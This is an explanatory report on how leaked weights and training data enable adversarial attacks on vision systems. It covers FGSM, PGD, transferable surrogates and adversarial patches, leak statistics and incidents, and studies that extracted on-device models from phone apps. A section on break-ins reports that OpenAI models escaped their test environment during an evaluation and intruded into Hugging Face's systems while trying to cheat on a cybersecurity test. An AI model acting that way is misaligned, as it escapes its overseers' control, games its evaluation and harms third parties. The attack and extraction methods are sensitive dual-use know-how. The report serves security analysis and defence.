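# How leaked model weights and training data help attacks on deployed vision systems

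## What is a white-box attack, and what must an attacker know to mount one?

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene in front of a camera, that makes the system give a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and people often notice nothing odd about it. Such attacks matter wherever software acts on images that no human checks first, as in phone apps, filters that screen uploads for banned material, face recognition, cars and the sorting of military imagery. These are all deployed vision systems, a term that here covers the whole product in use, including the model, cameras, preprocessing, tracking and any human checks.

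A white-box attack is one computed with full knowledge of the target model's architecture and weights. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004, when researchers got spam past simple classifiers with a few well-chosen changes to the text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) places the turning point for image models in 2013, when two groups independently found that they could use a model's own mathematics to calculate a change that would mislead it. Both methods required the model itself.

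### Weights, loss and gradient

An image reaches a model as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces a score for every possible label. The arrangement of the layers is called the architecture, and the learned numbers they multiply by are called the weights. Together these determine the model's behaviour, so anyone who has both can run an exact copy.

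Engineers start with random weights and adjust them using a collection of labelled images, the training data. They measure the model's error with a function called the loss. For a classifier, this is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving each weight a small amount in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry, and repeats this many times over the data.

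An attacker uses the same gradient method as training but holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The gradient now has one entry per number in the image, and moving the image along it raises the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) combines attack and training in one expression. The inner step, which is the attack, finds the change to the image that raises the loss most. The outer step picks the weights that keep even this worst loss low. Together, the two steps are adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them.

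### One step or many

The attacker has to accept some limit, since otherwise it would be enough to paste in a photograph of something else. The usual limit is a number called epsilon (ε), and no entry of the image may change by more than that. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very cheap attack under this limit, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

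x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) )

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every number in the image moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Changing each number by 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave a photograph. That is roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

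A single step relies on the gradient pointing the same way throughout. In a linear model it does, but in a deep network the gradient shifts as the image moves, and as *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) explains, one step may then head in a slightly wrong direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

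x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

The step size is α, and Π keeps each entry within ε of its original value. A single step of size ε gives FGSM again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used an early version in which each pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, moved by 1 per step, for 20 steps when ε was 16. They also pushed images towards the label the model considered least likely, instead of just away from the correct one. This makes the model label a dog as something like an aeroplane, rather than as another breed of dog.

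PGD can still fail on a given image, and it isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible change. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and very small photographs, but PGD has been a standard test of robustness ever since.

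### Why a hundredth per pixel is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why changes this small can matter with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above zero. The colour picture has 150,528 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose some weights are 0.001, the rest are −0.001, and ε is 0.01.

An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can nudge each input in the direction that moves the total toward a wrong answer. One nudge shifts the total by only 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, but all 150,528 nudges push the same way, so together they shift it by about 1.5. That is enough to lower a classifier's confidence in the right answer from 68% to 32%, under the standard conversion of scores into probabilities.

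An attacker without the weights might guess the signs at random, but nearly all the nudges would then cancel out. The remaining shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs and is typically about 0.004, nearly 400 times smaller than with the correct signs. Larger nudges can't make up the difference, because ε would have to be almost 4 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Random noise also fools real models far less often than a computed change does, even when the noise is much larger.

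Suppose the attacker has a surrogate, a stand-in model of their own, whose weights agree in sign with the target's on 60% of the inputs. The surrogate is a poor copy, but 60% of the nudges push the total the right way and 40% push it back, so the net effect is 20% and the total shifts by about 0.3. That is a fifth of the shift the full weights would give, and nearly 80 times what guessing gives. If the attacker can use an ε of 0.05, the shift returns to 1.5.

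The third case explains why attacks transfer, meaning they succeed against a model other than the one the attacker made them on. The surrogate only has to agree with the target somewhat more often than chance, across a very large number of inputs. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the general rule in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. When the changes are small and the limit is on their overall size, the increase in loss from a transfer attack, divided by the increase from a white-box attack, equals the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. This ratio is 1 when the gradients align perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the example, if the surrogate's weights are also all of one size, the cosine is exactly 0.2. A larger target gradient also lets any attack do more damage, whatever the surrogate.

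The arithmetic plainly holds for real linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used an ε of 0.25, which is less drastic than it sounds for digits that are almost pure black and white. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) ran the nearest check for a deep network in *Prior Convictions*. They gave FGSM the correct sign for a random 20% of the inputs and a random sign for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were right overall. With ε at 0.05, the network misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 photographs, though it may have got some of those wrong without the attack.

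*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an ordinary image and its FGSM version do not lie in one linear region of a deep network, although the linear account assumes they do. The networks were also less linear in the attack direction than in random directions. So the example explains why even partial agreement in sign helps an attacker so much, but it cannot predict how often an attack on a particular network will succeed.

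### What the attacker has to know

Demontis and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data; the features, meaning the form in which the input reaches the model; the learning algorithm, which covers the kind of model and its training objective; and the learned parameters, or weights. For images, learning the features takes almost no effort, because they are the pixels. Biggio and Roli add that even an attacker with supposedly zero knowledge knows something about the training data. For example, an animal classifier must have learned from pictures of animals.

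The table leaves out the features, since every attacker on an image model knows them, and shows what the other parts allow.

| Attacker | Training data | Architecture | Weights | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, everything known | yes | yes | yes | the target itself |
| White-box, weights without data | no | yes | yes | the target itself |
| Grey-box, data and architecture | yes | yes | no | a surrogate of the same design, trained on the same images |
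| Grey-box, data only | yes | no | no | a surrogate of guessed design, trained on the same images |
| Grey-box, architecture only | no | yes | no | a surrogate of the same design, trained on similar images |
| Black-box | no | no | no | a surrogate built on guesses, or estimates from the target's answers to queries |

Authorities disagree about whether the second row counts as white-box. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, and call an attacker with the weights but not the data grey-box. That definition obscures the fact that an attacker with leaked weights can run PGD without the training data. The PGD formula contains only the weights, the image, its label and the loss. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), which catalogues the information that published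 attacks use, lists the parameters and the loss function as requirements for white-box PGD, and lists no data. A second version, in which the attacker chooses the loss, needs no information about the training. Leaked weights and their architecture are therefore sufficient, and this report uses "white-box" for any attacker who has both.

Training data alone does not give an attacker the target's gradients. The attacker must still choose an architecture and train a surrogate. Even if every choice is right, the surrogate will differ from the target, because training starts from random values and two runs on the same images end with different weights. The surrogate's gradients will probably align better with the target's than if it had been trained on other images, but the improvement has to be measured and may be small. In experiments with handwritten 8s and 9s, Demontis and colleagues trained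 surrogates on images the target had never used, and the attacks still transferred. Cutting the surrogates' training set to a fifth of its size made little difference to the best of them.

The boundary between grey-box and black-box is even less fixed. An attacker who has similar data and guesses the type of model is black-box in the paper by Demontis and colleagues but grey-box in the one by Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote both. A description of what the attacker has is therefore safer to rely on than the label. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues treat white-box and black-box as the ends of a spectrum and expect a real attacker to fall somewhere in between. At every point on that spectrum, the attacker prepares whatever model is available, computes the gradients, and uses them to alter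 the image.

Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how badly a system can fail in the worst case. However, an attack made on a smoother surrogate model occasionally does more damage than one made directly on the target, because PGD can get stuck when the target's loss is very irregular.

### Files and cameras

All of the arithmetic above assumes that the attacker can set every pixel. This is true in a digital attack, such as getting a banned picture past an upload filter, because the attacker makes the file. To control every pixel of a camera's images, the attacker would have to get between the sensor and the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists one attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker must work from outside, because an enemy far enough inside a military network to edit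 its images could also launch more destructive attacks.

An attacker working from outside the system must use a physical attack, which changes the object or scene that the camera photographs. Kurakin and colleagues were the first to test whether small adversarial changes survive being photographed. They computed adversarial images with full knowledge of a Google classifier, Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. A large fraction still fooled the model, although the attack did not account for the effects of the printer or the lens. The conditions were favorable to the attack, with flat pages, indoor light and the phone held roughly straight on.

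*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an attack that allowed for the effects of printing and photographing, by computing the loss on the model's predictions for the photographed prints. With changes of 2 to 16 steps out of 255, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, though the test used only six images. The same images worked poorly as attacks when given to the model as files, so a change tuned for the camera differs from one tuned for a file. To find it, the attacker needs both the weights and a fair idea of what printing and photographing do to a picture. The underlying calculation still applies, however, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes digital attacks as impractical but as the basis of physical ones.

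Most physical attacks make visible changes. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that an attacker places in a scene to make a model fail. A patch covers only part of the image but can change that part by any amount. In the linear example, a patch that changes 2% of the picture's values by half the brightness range shifts the total by 1.5, the same as changing every value by 0.01.

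Brown and colleagues made their patch by pasting it into many different images at random positions, sizes and angles, and following the gradient to raise the average probability of one chosen label. This averaging lets the patch work in scenes its maker has never seen. In the white-box version, they trained one patch against five classifiers at once. One of the five classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The maker needs the weights only to create the patch, and anyone with a printer can then use it.

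A product with a camera usually contains more than a classifier. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, note that a surveillance system typically tracks people from frame to frame and may combine ordinary and thermal cameras, so a patch that hides someone in one frame may achieve little if the tracker picks them up again in the next. An attacker can compute the patch from the detector's weights, but those weights contain no information about the tracker or the thermal camera.

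## How often do model weights and training sets leak from the organisations that hold them?

Nobody systematically counts leaks of model weights or training sets. The evidence comes from scattered public incidents, a large scan of badly secured servers, and surveys that ask companies whether anyone has breached their AI. None of these sources gives a leak rate for vision systems, and most of the well-known cases involve language models.

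### Why nobody has a count

Leaks are hard to count because AI security has lacked an agreed definition of a single incident. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found no guidance on how an organisation should describe an AI security incident. It proposed a reporting scheme, which the European standards body ETSI used as the basis for a standard. Counting is difficult even with a scheme, because one flaw can cause several incidents and several flaws can combine to cause one. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but only from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so it places no duty on the maker of a face-recognition camera.

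Many thefts probably go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. Leaks of weights may also go unreported even when the company notices them. The law usually requires a company to tell customers if it loses their personal records, but often doesn't require it to tell anyone if it loses only a file of weights.

Published statements about theft seem to conflict, mostly because they define it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and arguably a second. RAND's examples are language models from Meta and the French company Mistral. In both cases, the files leaked through people who had received them legitimately, not through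 a break-in. Both reports concentrate on large general-purpose models, so a competitor could steal a small company's traffic-camera model without affecting either statement.

IBM's yearly survey of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute conducts, comes closest to giving a rate. In the latest edition, more than 20% of organisations had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications (IBM, 2026), compared with 13% in the first edition to study the subject (IBM, 2025). But all 602 organisations in the 2026 sample had suffered a data breach of some kind between March 2025 and February 2026, so the 20% is a share of breached organisations. If, for illustration, one organisation in four has a data breach in a year, 20% of the breached ones would be 5% of all organisations.

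Even 5% would be too high as an estimate of stolen weights, because IBM's question counts breaches of AI models and AI applications together. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). An intruder who reads customer records through a chatbot's plug-in, for example, has breached an AI application without accessing the model's weights. IBM's announcement gives no separate figure for stolen weights or training data. IBM's wording also changed from breaches "of" AI models or applications in 2025 to breaches "targeting" them in 2026, so part of the apparent rise may come from the new wording.

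### How the files can get out

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff, compromising suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND reviewed published cases and interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. It included a method if there was evidence that attackers had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched that it had been used secretly. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the methods.

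Those uses were mostly against ordinary computer systems, though, so the list shows what is feasible but not how often models are stolen. RAND's experts estimated the chance that one operation using each method would succeed against an average technology company with only standard security. They judged eight of the 38 methods feasible for the best-resourced attackers, such as states, but not for amateurs, criminal hackers or disgruntled employees. Most of the other 30 do not require state backing.

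RAND expected the theft of leading language models to be easier to spot because their weights take up terabytes, and a transfer that large stands out on a network. This assumption does not carry over to vision. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million weights, which take up roughly 100 megabytes, the size of an ordinary download. RAND also advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched machines, but a company that ships its model inside a phone or a camera cannot do that. Extracting models from products is a separate route to a leak, with its own evidence.

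Training data is even harder to contain than model weights. RAND notes that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they never had exclusive control of it. To get such data, an attacker may only need to learn where it came from.

### Files left open by accident

The largest count of exposed models comes from the security company Trend Micro. Engineers often package a program with everything it needs to run, including any AI model, in a bundle called a container image. They store these bundles on a server called a registry, from which other machines download them. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser scanned every public address in IPv4, the internet's older and still very common address system, for registries that should have been private but required no password.

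The scan found 8,817 registries. A detailed examination of 3,579 of them found 480 AI-related container images holding 1,453 unique models. The scan probably dates from 2024, since the source compares "this year" with 2023.

Almost half of the models were in the ONNX format. An ONNX file contains the architecture and weights in readable form, along with a specification of the inputs, so one download gives an attacker everything a white-box attack requires. Some of the registries belonged to companies that sell "smart city" surveillance, which Oliveira and Fiser did not name. The container images in those registries included face recognition, software for "urban behavior management" and the configuration of a traffic-inspection model. This is the clearest evidence that material from deployed vision systems leaks from company servers.

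Nobody knows how many registries exist, so we can't say what share 8,817 represents. The 1,453 models may include copies of public ones that engineers had downloaded. Those copies would give an attacker nothing secret, although knowing which public model a product uses would still help. If the registries that Oliveira and Fiser did not examine resemble those they did, the full set would hold about 3,600 models, less any duplicates. The rise from no AI images in 2023 to 480 overstates the growth, because the earlier study covered only registries at cloud providers, while the later one covered the whole public internet.

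It is not known whether anyone took the models. Oliveira and Fiser write that researchers spotted the smart-city problem before attackers exploited it, but they cite no access logs, and they list missing audit logs as a common fault of such registries. An independent researcher found 4,569 open registries and uploaded harmless files to 3,719 of them. Oliveira and Fiser inferred from server responses that 6,259 of the 8,817 registries in their own study would accept uploads. An attacker with that access could replace a model as well as copy it, and would then not need adversarial examples.

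A Microsoft research team exposed 38 terabytes of private files while publishing image-recognition models, in an incident often cited as an AI leak. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how the team shared the models through a download link that opened its entire storage account instead of one set of files. The link first appeared in July 2020, and Microsoft disabled it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

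The private files that Wiz names are backups of two employees' computers, which included passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The vision models were meant to be public, and Wiz identifies no secret weights or private training images among the other files. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Record, a security news site, that the exposure included no customer data. The incident is therefore a weak example of leaked vision material, but it shows how long an exposure can go unnoticed. The storage account looked private to anyone who inspected it, and Microsoft's cloud service records who uses such links only if the owner has turned on logging. The link also let visitors overwrite files, including the models that other researchers were downloading.

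Some accidents release source code but neither weights nor data. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, records that Anthropic published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error. An attacker would learn details such as the preprocessing steps from comparable code for a vision system, but could not compute a gradient from that code alone.

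### Break-ins

The clearest case of stolen weights involves an image model. In October 2022 NovelAI, a service that generates stories and pictures, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories, and copies of its image generator soon spread online. Its maker, Anlatan, later sent a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, complaining that a user was distributing its model and development code for the second time. This suggests the files were genuine, since a company has little reason to make that complaint about a fake. The case seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found no confirmed weight theft, unless that finding applies only to the leading developers. NovelAI's model generates pictures and does not act on camera images, so the theft gave nobody a way to evade a deployed vision system.

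In July 2026 an intruder reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI then announced the intruder was its own models, which had escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation.

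Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says that the only customer content accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested a link to the cybersecurity test that the models were trying to cheat on. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists what else was accessed: an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a small set of code repositories. Nothing in these accounts points to stolen weights or to vision data. But Hugging Face stores other developers' models, and an intruder with the same access and a different aim might have tried to steal them.

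Fireworks AI, which runs and customises AI models for more than 10,000 customers, lost both model weights and training data in October 2026. It discovered misuse of internal credentials on 6 October, and on 24 October intruders reached its development machines through a breached cloud provider. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), Fireworks reported on 9 November that the damage extended to secrets, datasets and incomplete models for a limited set of accounts. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, refers specifically to incomplete model weights.

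"Incomplete" could mean that a model was only partly trained or that its file was missing layers. A partly trained model would still run, and an attacker could use it as a surrogate whose gradients probably resemble those of the finished model. A file with missing layers would be much less useful. Neither report identifies the models as vision models.

The affair also shows how counts of leaks can go wrong. As 林 notes, the company first reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, so a database compiled from first statements would have recorded no AI material lost. Formal breach notices give the number of people affected, not the number of models or datasets taken, which remains unpublished. Uber has told drivers that thieves took their licence information from a vendor, which TechCrunch identified as Fireworks, and Bot Mutiny puts the number affected at about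 7,870 people in three states.

The thieves may not have been after weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group, which Fireworks linked to the resale of stolen access to language models. A training set may be incidental to criminals in that trade, and it is unclear whether they would keep it, sell it or ignore it.

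A break-in can also reveal where training data came from. In July 2026 a hacker took source code and customer data from Suno, a music generator. The OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) records that the hack revealed Suno's training sources, including YouTube Music and Deezer. Suno is not a vision system, but a list of sources for an image model would also help an attacker, who could collect similar pictures and train a surrogate.

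AI agents are probably making break-ins of this kind easier. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 actions by the agents that attacked it, and concluded that such tools make a long, patient campaign easier to carry out. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that criminals already use AI-assisted tools to speed up attacks. IBM's 2026 survey classed one malicious breach in four as AI-enabled, up from about one in six a year earlier. Most of those involved faked voices or faces and AI-written malware, so the survey is better evidence that crime in general is getting easier than that model theft is rising. How much AI agents have increased the theft of weights and training sets is unknown.

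### Insiders and licensed recipients

An employee who can already open the files doesn't need to defeat any security to reach them. RAND's experts, who disagreed about much else, generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examined how rivals might obtain the techniques behind AI systems rather than the weights. Its participants rated routes through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states. The study counts careless conversation as a leak, but conversation can only reveal something as short as a technique, not 25 million weights, so the finding applies to weights only where an employee can copy the file.

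Public cases of insider theft seldom specify what was taken. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites US criminal charges against a Google employee accused of taking AI-related trade secrets to start a company in China, and a lawsuit by Yahoo against an engineer. It describes both as theft of intellectual property and mentions neither weights nor training images. Trade secrets can include chip designs, code and business plans, so these cases add little to a count of leaked models. They do suggest why the count is low, since employers can often settle such cases privately and a court record appears only when someone sues or prosecutes.

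Leaks by recipients are better documented, because the files tend to end up in public. Meta gave LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week it was on public file-sharing sites. Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, Stable Diffusion, an image generator, appeared on the message board 4chan shortly before its planned public release in August 2022. That leak mattered little for secrecy, because the weights were about to be free for anyone to download.

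This route deserves more attention for vision systems than the three cases suggest. A company that licenses a face-recognition model to a camera maker, or sends photographs to a contractor for labelling, depends on the recipient's security as well as its own. RAND therefore counts vendors with access to information among its 38 methods.

### What the cases add up to

The table sorts the cases by route. "Not reported" means that no such loss appears in the public accounts, though one may have occurred.

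| Case | Route | Weights | Training data | Vision system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open container registries, about 2024 | accident | 1,453 models exposed; copying unknown | not reported | yes, some face-recognition and traffic systems |
| Microsoft research storage, 2020–2023 | accident | only models already public | no private training set identified | research models for image recognition |
| Claude Code, 2026 | accident | no, source code only | no | no |
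| NovelAI, 2022 | break-in | yes | not reported | no, an image generator |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | break-in | not reported | internal datasets and five customer datasets, apparently test material | no |
| Suno, 2026 | break-in | not reported | sources revealed | no, a music generator |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | break-in, partly through a supplier | incomplete models | yes, customers' datasets | not reported |
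| Google and Yahoo cases | insider | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | early leak, source unclear | yes, shortly before public release | not reported | no, an image generator |
| LLaMA, 2023 | recipient | yes | no | no |
| Mistral, 2024 | recipient | yes | no | no |

Weights demonstrably or reportedly left an organisation against its wishes in five of these cases: Stable Diffusion, NovelAI, LLaMA, Mistral and Fireworks. That is about one a year since 2022. The only two image models among them were generators, and none of the five is known to have come from a deployed vision system. By contrast, the registry scan found more than a thousand models open to strangers in a single survey, some of them from surveillance products in use. These two figures are too far apart for their average to mean much.

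At any given time, the weights of some deployed vision systems are almost certainly on open servers. There is perhaps a 90% chance that at least ten times as many weights and training sets are copied from servers, staff and suppliers each year as are publicly known. A single organisation's chance of such a loss is plausibly between a fraction of 1% and about 5% a year. The upper figure is based on IBM's survey and the assumption that a quarter of organisations suffer a breach each year, and undetected copying could make the true figure higher. None of the surveys covers vision companies separately, so their rate could fall anywhere in that range.

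## How easily can a model be taken out of a phone, car or camera?

When a product runs its vision model on the device, every buyer gets a copy of the model, so a company can lose control of it without any break-in, since a buyer may be an attacker. Some products avoid this by sending each picture to the company's server, which returns only an answer. But an app that has to work offline, or a car that has to brake within a fraction of a second, must run the model on the device.

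Unlike a published model, one shipped in a device can be encrypted so that nobody can read the file without a key. However, the device needs the real weights every time it runs the model, so it needs the key and has to decrypt the weights somewhere inside itself. An attacker who owns the device can search for the decrypted weights for months with no security team watching, and only has to succeed on one copy out of perhaps millions.

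### What encryption hides

An attacker can most easily get the model from its stored file, because a phone app is a compressed package that anyone can download and open. Encrypting the file prevents this unless the attacker can also find the key.

Encrypting a model file gives much less protection once the model is running. The app decrypts the file and loads the weights into working memory, which someone with full control of the phone can copy. Preventing this requires keeping the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a chip that the rest of the device cannot read.

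An attacker can also measure the physical side effects of the computation, which engineers call side channels. A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is handling. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) distinguishes physical attacks, which may need a probe on the device, from remote ones, which need only software running on the same machine. Remote attacks use differences in timing or in the use of shared memory, so they mainly threaten shared cloud servers. They often reveal a model's architecture rather than its weights. Encrypting the model file does not prevent these measurements, because the chip does its arithmetic on the decrypted numbers.

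| Route | Effect of encrypting the file | Effect of a trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored file | stops it, unless the attacker finds the key | can keep the key out of reach |
| Capturing the model in memory | does not stop it | stops it if the whole model stays inside |
| Measuring power, emissions or timing | does not stop it | does not stop it on its own |

### Phone apps in 2020 and 2021

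The best evidence comes from phone apps. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Their software searched each app for machine-learning code and model files, and found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone. It then checked whether each model file was encrypted by measuring how random its bytes looked, since an encrypted file, unlike an ordinary model file, looks almost perfectly random.

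By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models unprotected. To take one of these models, an attacker only had to download the app and unpack it. Many of the apps performed security checks, including 872 that used liveness detection, which tests whether the camera is seeing a live person or a photograph of one.

The other 866 apps encrypted their models. Sun and colleagues selected 82 of these and tried to copy the decrypted model from memory while the app ran. They captured models from 18 and reported a success rate of 66%. That rate does not describe all protected apps, because they could start the machine-learning function in only 29 of the 82. Some of the others would not install on the test phones, and some required a local bank account or phone number.

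Eighteen out of 29 is actually 62%, and 18 out of 82 is 22%. The 22% figure understates the weakness, because a criminal with a local bank account would get past an obstacle that stopped the researchers. But the 29 apps weren't a random sample, since the researchers favoured popular models and apps that looked easy. They allowed about two hours for each app and deliberately kept their methods simple, so a more skilled attacker would probably have captured some of the 11 models they missed.

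Extra layers of encryption did not necessarily help. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package. Sun and colleagues still found the models in memory, because the app had to decrypt both layers before it could use the models. In most of the successful extractions, the app had also left the decrypted model in memory after loading it, which gave an attacker more time to copy it.

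The 18 captured models could affect 347 apps because many developers don't train their own models. They license a ready-made package from a supplier such as SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition software, and every customer's app then contains the same encrypted model file. Sun and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the files and found one liveness model in 81 apps. Only 22% of the encrypted models appeared in just one app.

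The researchers broke into only some of the 347 apps, which make up 40% of the 866 apps with encrypted models. For the rest, they inferred that anyone who had captured a model from one app also had the model in the others, which is sound if the files are identical. A developer who protects an app carefully therefore gains little if another customer of the same supplier does not, because an attacker can choose the weakest app.

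*DeMistify*, a 2024 study by Ren, Zuo and colleagues, reported a higher success rate on a larger set of apps. From 427,471 popular free apps on Google Play in September 2021, their tool identified 2,207 that appeared to run models on the phone. The researchers discarded apps that crashed or had no recognisable machine-learning function, then tested 1,511 and succeeded with 1,250 (82.73%).

Here, the tool succeeded if it found the part of an app that ran the model and made it process pictures of the attacker's choosing, even if it extracted no weights. This lets an attacker query a private copy of the service without limit, with no server to detect or block the queries. That is very useful for training a surrogate, but it doesn't give the attacker the target's gradients.

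The difference matters most for the 1,025 apps whose model files were in custom formats that standard tools could not read. Ren and colleagues' tool worked on 92% of these, because each app contains the code that reads its own format. Someone who wanted the weights would still have to work out how to read the file. The tool did worst on the 85 apps with encrypted models, working on 38 of them (45%).

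| | Sun and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of apps | Google Play and two Chinese stores | Google Play only |
| Apps with on-device models | 1,468 | 2,207 identified, 1,511 tested |
| Apps with encrypted models | 866 (59%) | 85 (6% of those tested) |
| What counted as success | copying the decrypted model | making the app run its model on chosen inputs |
| Success on encrypted models | 18 of 29 apps that ran | 38 of 85 |
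| Success overall | not measured | 1,250 of 1,511 |

So the rise from 66% to 82.73% does not show that phone models became easier to steal. The two studies sampled apps from different stores, most apps in the second sample had no encryption, and the attackers obtained different things in each study. Even the two figures for encrypted models measure different kinds of success.

Both studies cover only Android, but other researchers have found and extracted model files from iPhone apps by searching for the file types that Apple's machine-learning software uses.

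### Phone apps in 2026

The most recent overview, *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), confirms that memory capture remains a threat to encrypted models, because apps still decrypt them to run them. But it describes stealing a model as "far from trivial". Some developers write their own encryption and their own software for running models, so an attacker has to work out how to find, decrypt and rebuild the model for that one product.

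This fits the older results. Tools that search for familiar file types and code do well on apps built from standard parts, but fail on some of the rest. Custom designs are protected mostly by the amount of skilled labour needed to take them apart. AI coding tools are probably reducing that labour, so the protection may be weaker now than the experiments of 2020 and 2021 suggest. There is no newer survey of comparable size to test this.

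A captured file may also need to be converted before an attacker can compute gradients with it. Phone software is built to run models, not train them, so its file formats leave out information that the gradient calculation requires. Huang and colleagues describe tools that convert such files back into a form that supports gradients, so the format is an inconvenience to an attacker rather than a real defence.

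One way developers can make extraction harder is obfuscation, which disguises the model's structure and weights without encrypting them. ModelObfuscator does this with about 1% more running time and 20% more memory, but researchers later showed that an attacker could undo it by watching the model run. With its successor, DynaMO, an attack recovered 53% of the weights instead of 99%, and DynaMO needed 28% more memory. The disguised model must still give the same answers as the original, so it has to assemble the information an attacker wants at some point during the calculation.

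Another defence ties the model to its app, so that a copied file gives poor predictions without a key derived from the app's signature. In one test, this worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added about half a second to their start-up time. However, the code that checks the key runs on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can study and alter it.

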